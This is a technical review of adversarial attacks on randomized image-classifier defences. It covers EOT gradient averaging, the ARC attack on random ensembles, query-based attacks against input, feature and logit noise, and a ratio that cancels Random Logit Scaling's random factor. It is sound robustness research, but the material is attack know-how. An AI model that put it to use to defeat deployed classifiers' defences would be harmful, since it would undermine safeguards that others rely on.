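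A 54% chance of getting each sign right is useful because an image has thousands of pixel values. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had gradients like this one, with independent noise, a one-draw step would move about 1,658 of them the right way and 1,414 the wrong way. For a small step, the expected rise in the loss is 8% of what it would be if every sign were correct. With 25 draws it is 38%, and with 100 draws 68%. The gain from each extra draw shrinks quickly, so an attacker with a fixed number of gradient computations may do better to use them for more steps.

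Taking many small steps averages out the noise almost as well as averaging many draws before a single step. Suppose the attacker takes 25 one-draw steps, small enough that the pixel never reaches the limit of the budget and its average gradient hardly changes. The pixel ends up on the correct side of its starting value about 66% of the time, compared with 69% for a single step that averages 25 draws first. Large steps lose this benefit, because a step of twice the budget moves a pixel from any position to one edge of the allowed range, and clipping erases what the earlier steps contributed. The result then depends only on the last draw, so the pixel ends up on the correct side 54% of the time, the same as for a single draw.

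Optimisation theory points the same way. In their work on random image transformations, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a standard bound for smooth convex problems, in which the error after $T$ noisy gradient steps is of order $1/T + \sigma/\sqrt{T}$ for gradient noise $\sigma$. With $k$ steps of $m$ draws each, the noise shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ and the bound becomes

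$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{km}}.$$

For a fixed total $km$, the second term doesn't change and the first is smallest with one draw per step, so the bound gives no reason to use EOT. But the bound assumes a convex loss, which networks don't have, and steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign, so experiments are needed to show whether EOT helps.

### Two random defences reduced to 0%

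The best-known successes of EOT are the attacks of Athalye and colleagues on Stochastic Activation Pruning and on random resizing. Dhillon and colleagues had tested their pruning defence only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each. They also had to stop the gradients from exploding, which happened because the defence divides by survival probabilities that can be very close to zero. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.015 and to 0% with 0.031.

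Xie and colleagues tested random resizing against an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. The network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues judged that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed set, so they sampled new patterns at every step. With 1,000 steps and 30 draws per step, their attack reached a 100% targeted success rate on 1,000 ImageNet images and reduced accuracy to 0%.

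The same team repeated the scoring under a much stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the network misclassifies the image ten times out of ten. The resizing defence's accuracy stayed at 0%, and the pruning defence's accuracy stayed below 10% at the larger budget, so lucky random draws do not explain these results.

### What happens without EOT

These results did not show whether EOT was responsible, because an attack with 1,000 steps is far stronger than the ones the designers had used, regardless of how many draws it averages. Gao and colleagues separated the effect of averaging from the effect of the extra steps by running the attacks again with one draw per step.

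The first experiment used a simple defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Each attack used 50 gradient computations, and the test covered 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Taking ten steps with five random draws per step worked as well as taking 50 steps with one draw per step, with success rates of 100% for untargeted attacks and 99% for targeted ones.

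They then took five published defences that other researchers had broken by averaging, kept the original attack code, and changed only the settings.

| Defence | Original attack (steps × draws) | Success | One draw per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 steps | 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 steps | 100% |
| Stochastic Activation Pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 steps | 100% |
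| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 steps | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detector | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 steps | 96.1% |

Against the resizing defence, an attacker taking 200 one-draw steps sees at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns, or 1.6%, yet the perturbation also works on the rest. The gradients for different patterns must therefore have a lot in common, which leaves little noise for EOT to remove.

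The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence about stochastic networks. The discontinuous activation keeps only the largest signals in a layer and is not random. The original attack averaged gradients over random points near the image because of the discontinuities. It also increased its samples from 100 to 20,000 during the attack, so the 1,000 in the table is a representative figure. The noise-based detector decides whether an image is adversarial by adding noise and checking how the output changes. Against this detector, the one-draw attack used as many gradients as the original and did 3.9 points worse, although Gao and colleagues did not tune its step size further.

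Several of the one-draw attacks needed smaller steps. For random cropping, Gao and colleagues cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.001. In their tests of randomized smoothing, small steps worked better for PGD without EOT and large steps for PGD with EOT. They conjecture that a noisy gradient is reliable only for small steps, which fits the arithmetic for a single pixel.

### When EOT still pays

EOT begins to help when the noise is large. Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers protected by randomized smoothing. At a noise level of $\sigma = 0.25$, PGD without EOT did well if it ran for more steps. At $\sigma = 0.5$, PGD with EOT (100 steps, ten noise draws per step) succeeded on 40.3% of images, while PGD without EOT (1,000 steps, one draw per step) succeeded on 34.8%. Both attacks used 1,000 gradient computations. Targeted attacks also gain more from EOT than untargeted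 ones, probably because reaching one particular class needs a more accurate direction.

The sign operation gives another reason to average. If a pixel's gradient is −1 on 90% of draws and +19 on the other 10%, its mean is +1, so raising the pixel value raises the expected loss. But a one-draw attack uses only the sign of each gradient, so nine steps out of ten will lower the value. More steps make this worse, because the errors no longer cancel. Averaging ten draws before taking the sign gives the right direction 65% of the time, because a single +19 outweighs the rest. Small one-draw steps can replace EOT only where the typical gradient and the mean gradient have the same sign.

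EOT is also practical if the attacker has spare memory, because the extra draws then add little time, whereas extra steps always take longer. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of steps, EOT improved the attack on smoothing in most settings. They recommend tuning a standard attack first and adding EOT afterwards. This order shows how weak an attack can be and still break the defence.

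### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

EOT implementations usually average the loss over separate noise draws. Many defences instead average the network's outputs and then choose a class. An attack on such a defence can also average the outputs first and then compute the loss. The gradients of these two objectives can point in quite different directions.

Consider two draws that give the true class probabilities of $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$. The attack has already fooled the second draw and has made no progress on the first. Cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, so the two gradients are

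$$\nabla\,\tfrac12\big(-\log p_1 - \log p_2\big) = -\tfrac12\Big(\frac{\nabla p_1}{p_1} + \frac{\nabla p_2}{p_2}\Big), \qquad \nabla\Big(-\log \tfrac{p_1+p_2}{2}\Big) = -\frac{\nabla p_1 + \nabla p_2}{p_1+p_2}.$$

The average of the losses weights the second draw by $1/0.01$ and the first by $1/0.99$, a ratio of 99 to 1, so nearly all the weight falls on the draw that the network already misclassifies. The loss of the average weights the two draws equally.

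The average loss can rise a lot without any new errors. Lowering the true class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 on the draw that is already misclassified adds 4.6 to that draw's loss but causes no new error. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.49 on the other draw adds only 0.7, even though with two classes this would make that draw misclassified too.

Averaging probabilities has a weakness of its own. Networks compute probabilities from logits with the softmax function, which flattens out near 0 and 1. With two classes, a small change in the logits changes a probability $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$. That is 0.0099 for both draws in the example, against 0.25 for an undecided draw at $p = 0.5$. The two draws get equal weight, but it is a very small one, and with more extreme probabilities the gradient can vanish altogether in computer arithmetic. An attacker can avoid this by averaging the logits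 and using the difference between two of them as the loss:

$$L_{\text{linear}} = \max_{j\ne y} F_j - F_y, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_z[f(x;z)].$$

Here $f$ gives the logits and $y$ is the true class. Every noise draw now counts equally, however confident the network's prediction is. As long as the same wrong class has the highest logit among the wrong classes in every draw, the loss is linear in the logits. Averaging the logits before computing the loss then gives the same result as averaging the losses, and the estimate from a few draws is unbiased, unlike an estimate of the logarithm of an average probability.

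### A stronger attack on random transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues compared these objectives on defences that apply a random sequence of transformations, such as blurring, cropping and colour changes, to each image. They were following up Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence whose designers had reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences. Because many of BaRT's transformations have no useful gradient, its designers had attacked it with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). In BPDA, the attacker runs the real transformation forwards but computes the gradient through a differentiable substitute, which for BaRT was a small trained network.

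Sitawarin and colleagues traced the problem to the substitute network. They rebuilt the defence on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a budget of 16/255. On a version with only differentiable transformations, the attack left 65% accuracy with BPDA gradients and 26% with exact ones. Even crudely assuming that every transformation leaves the image unchanged worked better than BPDA, leaving 41% accuracy. One reason is that the substitute network could move information by fewer than 11 pixels, while a crop can shift it much further across a 224-pixel image. Averaging over more draws does not correct this error, because it removes only the random part of an estimate and not the systematic bias.

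Using only differentiable transformations, the team then tuned a defence to be as robust as they could and looked for a stronger attack. The usual EOT objective, the average of cross-entropy losses, was the weakest of the four they tried. Cross-entropy on the average probabilities was stronger, and both objectives based on average logits were stronger still. The gradients of the stronger objectives also varied less from draw to draw. The team attributes the stronger attacks to this lower variance, which agrees with the theory, but the evidence is a correlation across a handful of attacks.

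Their final attack adds two more changes to the linear loss. In a residual network each block adds its result to its own input, so gradients can travel back either through the block or around it. The attack halves the part that goes through the block, because the part that goes around tends to transfer better between networks, and each draw is in effect a slightly different network. The attack also uses momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward:

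$$v \leftarrow \mu v + \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_m), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \gamma v,$$

with step size $\gamma$. If $\mu = 0.9$, a gradient from ten steps ago still counts for about a third of its original weight, so every step draws on much more than its own $m$ samples. The best value of $\mu$ varied from one defence to another. The attack therefore runs several momentum terms with different values and averages them, a method called AggMo.

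| Attack on the tuned defence | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| Usual EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, the usual EOT attack made an almost worthless defence look very strong. No single change accounts for the improvement over it. AggMo alone lowered accuracy to 23%, while the new loss and the gradient change together, without momentum, lowered it to 51%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the usual attack was already within four points of the best one.

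The stronger attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off. At ten draws per step, that is over 10,000 gradients per image, which makes adversarial training against it hardly feasible. Training with 50 steps instead raised robust accuracy on Imagenette only from 6.3% to 8.7%.

### AutoAttack's version for random defences

Few evaluators design an attack for each defence, and AutoAttack has a ready-made version for stochastic networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the public code, list its settings. It runs two attacks, both untargeted, without restarts and with 20 draws per step. Both are forms of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

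$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{s_y - \max_{i\neq y} s_i}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}},$$

where $s$ are the logits and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the largest and third largest. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes cross-entropy gradients vanish for confident predictions but leaves DLR unchanged.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* ran AutoAttack in nine tests of random defences, and in every test found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. Only three of the tests averaged 20 gradients per step, and in those the accuracy was 5.9, 22.6 and 26.5 percentage points lower than reported. The other six used variants of a single defence, which Croce and Hein attacked without averaging because its randomness had so little influence. Some of the nine tests also included a query attack, which the released version of AutoAttack for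 random defences omits.

It failed almost completely against the tuned transformation defence. Sitawarin and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% to 88.6%. Accuracy was still 83.8% when they counted an attack as successful if the network misclassified the image at any point during it, a rule that heavily favours the attacker. The standard four-attack version with ten draws per step did slightly better, but was still much weaker than plain PGD with EOT.

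They attribute part of the problem to AutoAttack stopping at an image's first misclassification. Auto-PGD's step-size schedule may also contribute. It starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it at fixed checkpoints unless at least 75% of recent steps raised the loss. If noise dominates the change in loss between steps, the loss rises about half the time whether or not the attack is making progress, so the step size will usually be halved at every checkpoint. Auto-PGD also returns to the image with the highest loss so far, but that loss may be high more because of a favourable noise draw than because of a good perturbation.

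*AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) corrects the selection problem by evaluating each candidate image 20 times instead of once and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy. This raised AutoAttack's success rate by up to ten percentage points on defences that clean images with a diffusion model. The correction does not change the gradient estimate, so it would not by itself make up the difference on random transformations.

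There is no common standard for testing random defences. The RobustBench leaderboard accepts only defences with a fully deterministic forward pass, according to the copy of its rules at Ecosyste.ms. Teams that propose random defences therefore have to choose their own attack settings, and software defaults can be weak. The version of Auto-PGD in the Torchattacks library lets the user set the number of draws but runs only ten steps by default, compared with 100 in AutoAttack.

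### Networks picked at random from a small set

A better estimate of the expected gradient does not always make a better attack, contrary to what we have assumed so far. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows this for defences that hold a few trained networks and pick one at random for each prediction. With two networks, an attacker can compute the expected gradient exactly by weighting each network's gradient by its probability, but the attack can still fail.

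Following the expected gradient can fail even when a successful attack is within the attacker's budget. Suppose a defence picks between two linear classifiers with equal probability, and both classify a point correctly. Their decision boundaries are at right angles, each 0.8 away from the point, and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. Moving straight towards either boundary crosses it, which makes the defence wrong on half of its predictions. But the two gradients are perpendicular and equally long, so their average points diagonally between them. A diagonal move of length 1 advances only 0.71 towards each boundary and crosses neither.

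Better optimisation would not fix this. If each classifier's score equals its distance to the boundary, the expected cross-entropy is 0.65 at the end of the diagonal and 0.58 at the end of the direct route. The end of the diagonal maximises the expected loss but causes no errors. Averaging the logits leads to the same diagonal. The expected loss increases as both classifiers get closer to a mistake, whereas the error rate changes only when one of them makes a mistake.

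Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it approximates the decision boundary as flat and finds the nearest point on it. It adds a step in that direction to the current perturbation, long enough to cross the boundary, then rescales the result to the permitted size. It keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise, which it can check directly because there are only a few networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear classifiers with two classes, ARC always finds an adversarial perturbation if one exists and every network classifies the original input correctly. PGD on the expected loss has no such guarantee. ARC does not necessarily find the best perturbation, and for deep networks the flat boundary is only an approximation.

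They tested ARC on pairs of networks built by boosted adversarial training, in which the second network learns from adversarial examples made for the first. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a pair of small residual networks had a robust accuracy of 61.1% under PGD on the exact expected loss, but 40.7% under ARC. A single adversarially trained network of the same design scored 45.7% under ordinary PGD, so the pair, which had seemed 15 points more robust, was actually five points less robust. The pattern was the same on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, where the pair scored 35.9% under PGD and 19.5% under ARC, and the single network scored 24.3%.

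Another experiment confirms that the objective is the problem. Restarting PGD ten times and keeping the perturbation with the highest expected loss raised robust accuracy slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%, even though this should only strengthen the attack.

The effect should be greatest when the networks' gradients point in different directions, which some training methods encourage. Dbouk and Shanbhag made a random ensemble from three networks trained with DVERGE to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the perturbations made for the others and none of those made for itself. The ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the expected loss and 14.9% under ARC. The effect is usually smaller for Gaussian noise on an image, because the draws share one set of weights and their gradients tend to have a common direction. ARC also cannot replace EOT in general, because it has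 to visit every network at every step, which is impossible when the noise is continuous.

For the boosted pairs, the designers' procedure chose the probabilities that gave the highest robust accuracy under PGD, which put about 90% on the first network. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability and measured robust accuracy under ARC, it was always highest with the first network alone.

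## Attacks that query for scores

Score-based attacks replace the gradients of the previous section with comparisons between a network's scores for slightly different images. Most of them track the margin

$$f(x) = M_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} M_j(x),$$

where $M_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$ and $y$ is the true class. The margin is positive while the network classifies the image correctly and negative once it doesn't.

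### Two ways to use a difference in scores

Some attacks estimate the gradient. The attacker draws a random direction $u$ from a standard Gaussian, moves the image a small step $\mu$ along it and measures how the margin changes. Averaging over $q$ directions gives

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(x+\mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i .$$

Directions that raise the margin get positive weight and those that lower it get negative weight, so for small steps their weighted average points roughly along the true gradient. The attacker then moves the image in the opposite direction and clips it to the budget, as in PGD. The Natural Evolution Strategies attack (NES) works like this, and ZO-signSGD is similar but uses only the sign of the estimate. Bandit needs fewer queries because it reuses earlier estimates, relying on the fact that gradients change little from one step to the next and tend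 to be similar at neighbouring pixels.

Other attacks search at random, proposing a change and keeping it only if the margin falls, so they use only the sign of the change in margin. Square changes a square patch at a random position. SimBA tries one direction at a time from a fixed set of perpendicular directions, first one way and then the other. SignHunter changes every pixel by the full budget, up or down, and flips the direction for groups of pixels at a time.

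### How noise hides the change in the margin

Take a defence that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\nu$ to the image on every query. If the margin is roughly linear near $x$, with gradient $g$, the attacker observes

$$f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) - f(x+\nu v_2) \approx \mu\, g\cdot u + \nu\, g\cdot(v_1 - v_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two noise draws. The first term is the signal, with standard deviation $\mu\|g\|$. The second is noise, with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\nu\|g\|$. Their ratio is $\sqrt2\,\nu/\mu$, whatever the size of the gradient.

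The chance of a wrong sign follows from a geometric argument. Divide the signal and the noise by their own standard deviations and plot them as the two coordinates of a point. Both are Gaussian and independent, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The noise reverses the sign when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(\sqrt2\,\nu/\mu)$. Dividing their combined angle by the full circle gives

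$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\Big(\frac{\sqrt2\,\nu}{\mu}\Big).$$

A gradient estimate combines many directions, so it can tolerate frequent wrong signs if the attacker makes enough queries. Under the same linear model, for an image with thousands of values, noise multiplies the number of directions needed for a given accuracy by about $1 + 2\nu^2/\mu^2$. The table applies both formulas to noise of $\nu = 0.02$, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

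| Attacker's step $\mu$ | Chance of a wrong sign | Directions needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49% | 801 times as many |
| 0.01 | 39% | 9 times as many |
| 0.02 | 30% | 3 times as many |
| 0.05 | 16% | 1.3 times as many |

An attacker can repeat each query $M$ times and average the answers, which is the black-box version of EOT. This divides the noise by $\sqrt M$, so multiplying the step by $k$ helps as much as $k^2$ repeats, without extra queries. For example, increasing the step from 0.001 to 0.01 helps as much as 100 repeats. Curvature limits how large the step can be, because the margin stops being linear over a large step.

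Random search has a further weakness if it stores the score of the current image instead of querying it again. Noise can make the stored score so low that better images fail to beat it. If 100 candidates are all exactly as good as the current image, the lowest of their noisy scores will on average be 2.5 standard deviations below the true value. The search accepts that candidate without gaining anything, and from then on rejects most changes that would help.

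### Random Noise Defense and the attacker's step

Qin and colleagues used optimisation theory and found that the effectiveness of their Random Noise Defense depends on the ratio $\nu/\mu$. Their bound on the number of queries grows with $(\nu/\mu + 0.71)^2$. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that an attacker needs that many queries, and Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) criticise the analysis for this reason in *Dashed Line Defense*. The bound on the chance of a wrong sign is also an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that wrong signs are that likely. Under their approximations, Qin and colleagues' bound on this chance is about $2\nu/\mu$, which exceeds 100% once the noise $\nu$ is more than half the step $\mu$.

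Qin and colleagues' experiments support the ratio better than their theorems do. Attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image, and they generally failed more often as the noise grew or the attacker's step shrank. But when noise and step were both 0.01, NES failed on almost no CIFAR-10 images. Under the linear model, NES would need only about three times as many directions there, which 10,000 queries can cover. Qin and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how well small noise defends because those studies did not consider that an attacker could enlarge the step. They also found that enlarging the step helps only up to a point. On ImageNet, raising the step $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for Bandit.

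They then tested repeated queries against noise of 0.02. The table gives the share of attacks that failed with 1, 5 and 10 repeats.

| Attack and query budget | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| NES, 10,000 | 48.4 / 45.2 / 44.3% | 76.2 / 77.5 / 78.1% |
| NES, 10,000 × repeats | 48.4 / 36.1 / 34.2% | 76.2 / 70.5 / 69.1% |
| ZO-signSGD, 10,000 | 49.3 / 44.8 / 42.1% | 82.5 / 84.2 / 86.1% |
| ZO-signSGD, 10,000 × repeats | 49.3 / 37.4 / 34.9% | 82.5 / 76.1 / 74.0% |
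| Bandit, 10,000 | 69.6 / 58.2 / 54.3% | 60.4 / 52.3 / 49.0% |
| Square, 10,000 | 30.1 / 16.2 / 12.1% | 35.3 / 20.0 / 17.1% |
| SignHunter, 10,000 | 36.7 / 22.4 / 19.1% | 53.2 / 45.6 / 43.1% |
| SimBA, 10,000 | 65.0 / 46.7 / 39.6% | 89.1 / 87.8 / 86.9% |

With a fixed query budget, repeating queries helped Square and SignHunter much more than NES and ZO-signSGD. The linear model explains the difference. For a given number of queries, the error variance of a gradient estimate is proportional to $M + 2\nu^2/\mu^2$. In the NES tests $\nu/\mu$ was 20, so this expression equals 801 without repeats ($M = 1$) and 810 with ten ($M = 10$). Querying new directions averages out the noise as effectively as repeating queries, and it also explores more of the image. A random search must make a yes-or-no decision at each comparison, so repeats help by making those decisions more accurate. Bandit and ECO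 do not fit this pattern. Bandit estimates gradients but gained from repeats, probably because it updates its estimate from very few queries at a time. ECO, another search attack, did worse with repeats, and its failure rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 72.0% to 79.3%.

Noise also hinders Square less because its changes are large. A square that covers 10% of the image and moves each value by 0.1, from one edge of the budget to the other, changes the image as much as a Gaussian step of 0.032. With noise of 0.02, the measured change in score has the wrong sign about 23% of the time. The attack uses smaller squares as it proceeds, and the error rate is 39% for a square covering 1% of the image.

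Qin and colleagues concluded that repeating queries has a limited effect on their defence, partly because their bound keeps a term proportional to $\nu^4/\mu^2$ however many repeats the attacker makes. But with infinitely many repeats, the attacker would see the exact expected margin, a deterministic function open to an ordinary attack. The leftover term therefore comes from the proof and does not limit the attacker. The NES and ZO-signSGD tests also used a step of 0.001, at which ten repeats still leave the sign wrong 46% of the time. A larger step would have reduced this error with far fewer queries than adding repeats.

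When the team tuned both the step and the number of repeats for each attack, the defence with noise of 0.02 looked much weaker. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, NES failed on only 5.0% of images and Square on 11.6%, although SimBA still failed on 54.9% and ECO on 68.8%. On ImageNet, Square was the best attack and failed on 10.1%. An attacker can choose the best method, so the lowest failure rate is the relevant measure of the defence.

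More noise gives more protection if the network can tolerate it. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the WideResNet on noisy images so that they could raise the noise to 0.05. Accuracy on clean images fell from 96.6% to 92.4%, and the lowest failure rate among the tuned attacks rose to 37.8%, which was the rate for Square. Without noise at prediction, the same fine-tuned network stopped Square on only 6.1% of images. In an adversarially trained network, noise of 0.05 raised Square's failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.5% to 87.4%.

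### The case for very small noise

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021), one of the studies that Qin and colleagues had in mind, argued that even less noise is enough, and proposed 0.01 or even 0.001. Noise of 0.01 lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet network only from 76.1% to 75.5%. Byun and colleagues attacked 250 ImageNet images with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 and up to 20,000 queries.

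| Attack | No noise | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| SimBA with low-frequency changes | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% |
| Bandit | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% |

These success rates come from attacks run largely at their published settings. Byun and colleagues considered larger steps but rejected them, arguing that they make the gradient estimate less accurate. They didn't test how the gain from larger steps compares with this loss of accuracy, and the results of Qin and colleagues depend on that comparison.

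With ten repeats per query and ten times the budget, success hardly changed for low-frequency SimBA, at 11.2%, and fell to 9.2% for Bandit. Under the linear model, repeats probably did so little for SimBA because its steps were small relative to the noise. An ImageNet image in these tests has 150,528 values, so a step of $\ell_2$ length 0.2 changes it only as much as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005. For a typical direction, noise of 0.01 would make the sign wrong 49% of the time, and ten repeats would reduce this only to 46%. The search did barely move, with an average SimBA perturbation of length 0.57 under noise of 0.01, compared with 4.02 on the undefended network.

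Bandit did better against the larger noise than against the smaller, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. A likely reason is that noise sometimes causes a wrong prediction by chance, and thousands of queries give this many opportunities to happen. On clean CIFAR-10 images, noise of 0.01 changed the prediction on 2.1% of draws, compared with 0.2% for noise of 0.001. Averaging ten answers removes most of these errors, which would explain why Bandit's success fell when queries were repeated.

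Byun and colleagues also argued that averaging cannot fully recover the scores, because a nonlinear network's average output under noise differs from its noise-free output. Their example is the function $F(x) = x^\top x$ with $d$ inputs, where noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ raises the average by $d\sigma^2$. For an ImageNet image and $\sigma = 0.01$, the error is about 15. However, this error is the same for every image, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from another. The noise-free output is also the wrong quantity to estimate, because the deployed network always runs with noise.

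### Noise in the hidden layers

A defender can also add the noise inside the network. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, derive the same arctangent for this case, with one extra factor. If the noise enters at a layer with values $h$, the chance of a wrong sign in the linear model is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\Big(\frac{\sqrt2\,\nu}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla_h f\|}{\|\nabla_x f\|}\Big).$$

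Noise therefore hides more from an attacker where the margin is sensitive to the layer's values. This sensitivity grew relative to the margin's sensitivity to the input when the team moved images one gradient step towards misclassification, so the protection may strengthen as an attack proceeds.

Sensitive layers also make ordinary predictions less stable, so a fair comparison requires equal clean accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 VGG19 network, Nguyen and colleagues set the noise so that it reduced clean accuracy by about two percentage points in each case. The table gives accuracy under attack with 10,000 queries, first without repeats and then with ten repeats per query.

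| Attack | Noise on the input | Noise in the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 27.1% → 3.2% | 58.4% → 23.1% |
| SignHunter | 21.8% → 7.6% | 42.4% → 17.0% |
| NES | 58.0% → 78.8% | 77.9% → 86.0% |

Noise in the hidden layers protected this network better against all three attacks. On other networks the difference was often small, and on an ImageNet ResNet-50 the two designs were about equal. Repeats again helped random search and hurt NES, this time badly, because they took up queries that NES could have used to try new directions.

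The evidence that sensitivity explains the advantage is mixed. When equal noise was added to one layer of VGG19 at a time, adding it to the most sensitive of the four layers tested gave the best protection against Square and NES. Adding it to the second most sensitive layer gave the worst protection against Square but the best against SignHunter.

The analysis also assumes that the noise leaves the network's average output unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful if it fools the expected classifier. Under this assumption, every adversarial example for the original network also works against the noisy network, so the defence can only make adversarial examples harder to find.

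### The query budget

Allowing an attack fewer queries makes a defence that slows attacks look better, but it also makes an undefended network look better, so a short test can understate what the defence adds. In the ImageNet tests of Nguyen and colleagues, an undefended transformer called DeiT kept 46.7% accuracy against NES with 1,000 queries and 0.8% with 10,000. With noise added to the input, the figures were 75.8% and 65.9%. The noise therefore raised accuracy by 29 percentage points in the shorter test and 65 in the longer one.

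Budgets in the literature range from 1,000 to 20,000 queries, and evaluations that repeat each query to average out the noise often multiply the budget. A fixed budget measures what an attacker can do with a set number of queries. Scaling the budget to allow for repeats tests whether removing the noise makes the attack work.

Many papers also report the average number of queries per successful attack, but this figure can fall when a defence becomes stronger. In one test of a random defence on CIFAR-10, Bandit's average dropped from 213 queries to 4 while its success rate dropped from 100% to 1.6%. The second average included only the images that Bandit could break almost at once.

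### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) describes a defence that multiplies all the logits by a random factor $m$ without changing the image or the network. The factor is drawn afresh for every query, for example uniformly between 0.5 and 10. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy are unaffected. With the example range, the margin between two logits for the same image can vary by up to a factor of 20 from one query to the next.

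Dashtbani and colleagues compared it with earlier defences on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. They ran Square for up to 1,000 steps on 2,000 images, with 1, 5 or 10 queries per candidate image, so the total budget ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

| Defence | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise of 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
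| Noise in the hidden layers | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Noise added to the logits | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

Logit scaling had the lowest attack success rates throughout. Part of its lead may come from the scoring, because input noise, unlike logit scaling, which never does this, sometimes produces a wrong label by chance, and an attack can count that as a success. The lead also shrank with more repeats. In a further test on 1,000 images, using 100 queries per candidate raised the attack success rate against both versions of logit scaling to between 73% and 74%.

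Without repeats, success against the 0.5-to-10 version rose only from 54.3% to 56.4% when the query budget doubled from 5,000 to 10,000. Dashtbani and colleagues interpret this as "genuine robustness" rather than delay. But a search stuck on a lucky score would produce the same flat curve. The defence also never changes a label, so every adversarial example that fools the undefended network fools the defended one too.

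#### Cancelling the scale factor

An attacker doesn't have to average the random factor away, because it cancels in a ratio. Let $z$ be the original logits and $p'$ the probabilities that the network returns after scaling. The logarithm of each probability is the scaled logit minus a constant shared by all classes, so $\log p'_y - \log p'_a = m(z_y - z_a)$. Dividing two such gaps gives

$$\frac{\log p'_y - \log p'_a}{\log p'_y - \log p'_b} = \frac{m(z_y-z_a)}{m(z_y-z_b)} = \frac{z_y - z_a}{z_y - z_b},$$

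where $a$ is the strongest wrong class and $b$ is another wrong class. With logits of 8, 5 and 2, for example, the ratio is 0.5 for every $m$. It reaches zero exactly when class $a$ catches up with the true class, so a search can minimise it. The DLR loss in AutoAttack is built in the same way. One drawback is that an attack can also lower the ratio by pushing class $b$ down. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of all the logits would reduce this problem and still cancel $m$.

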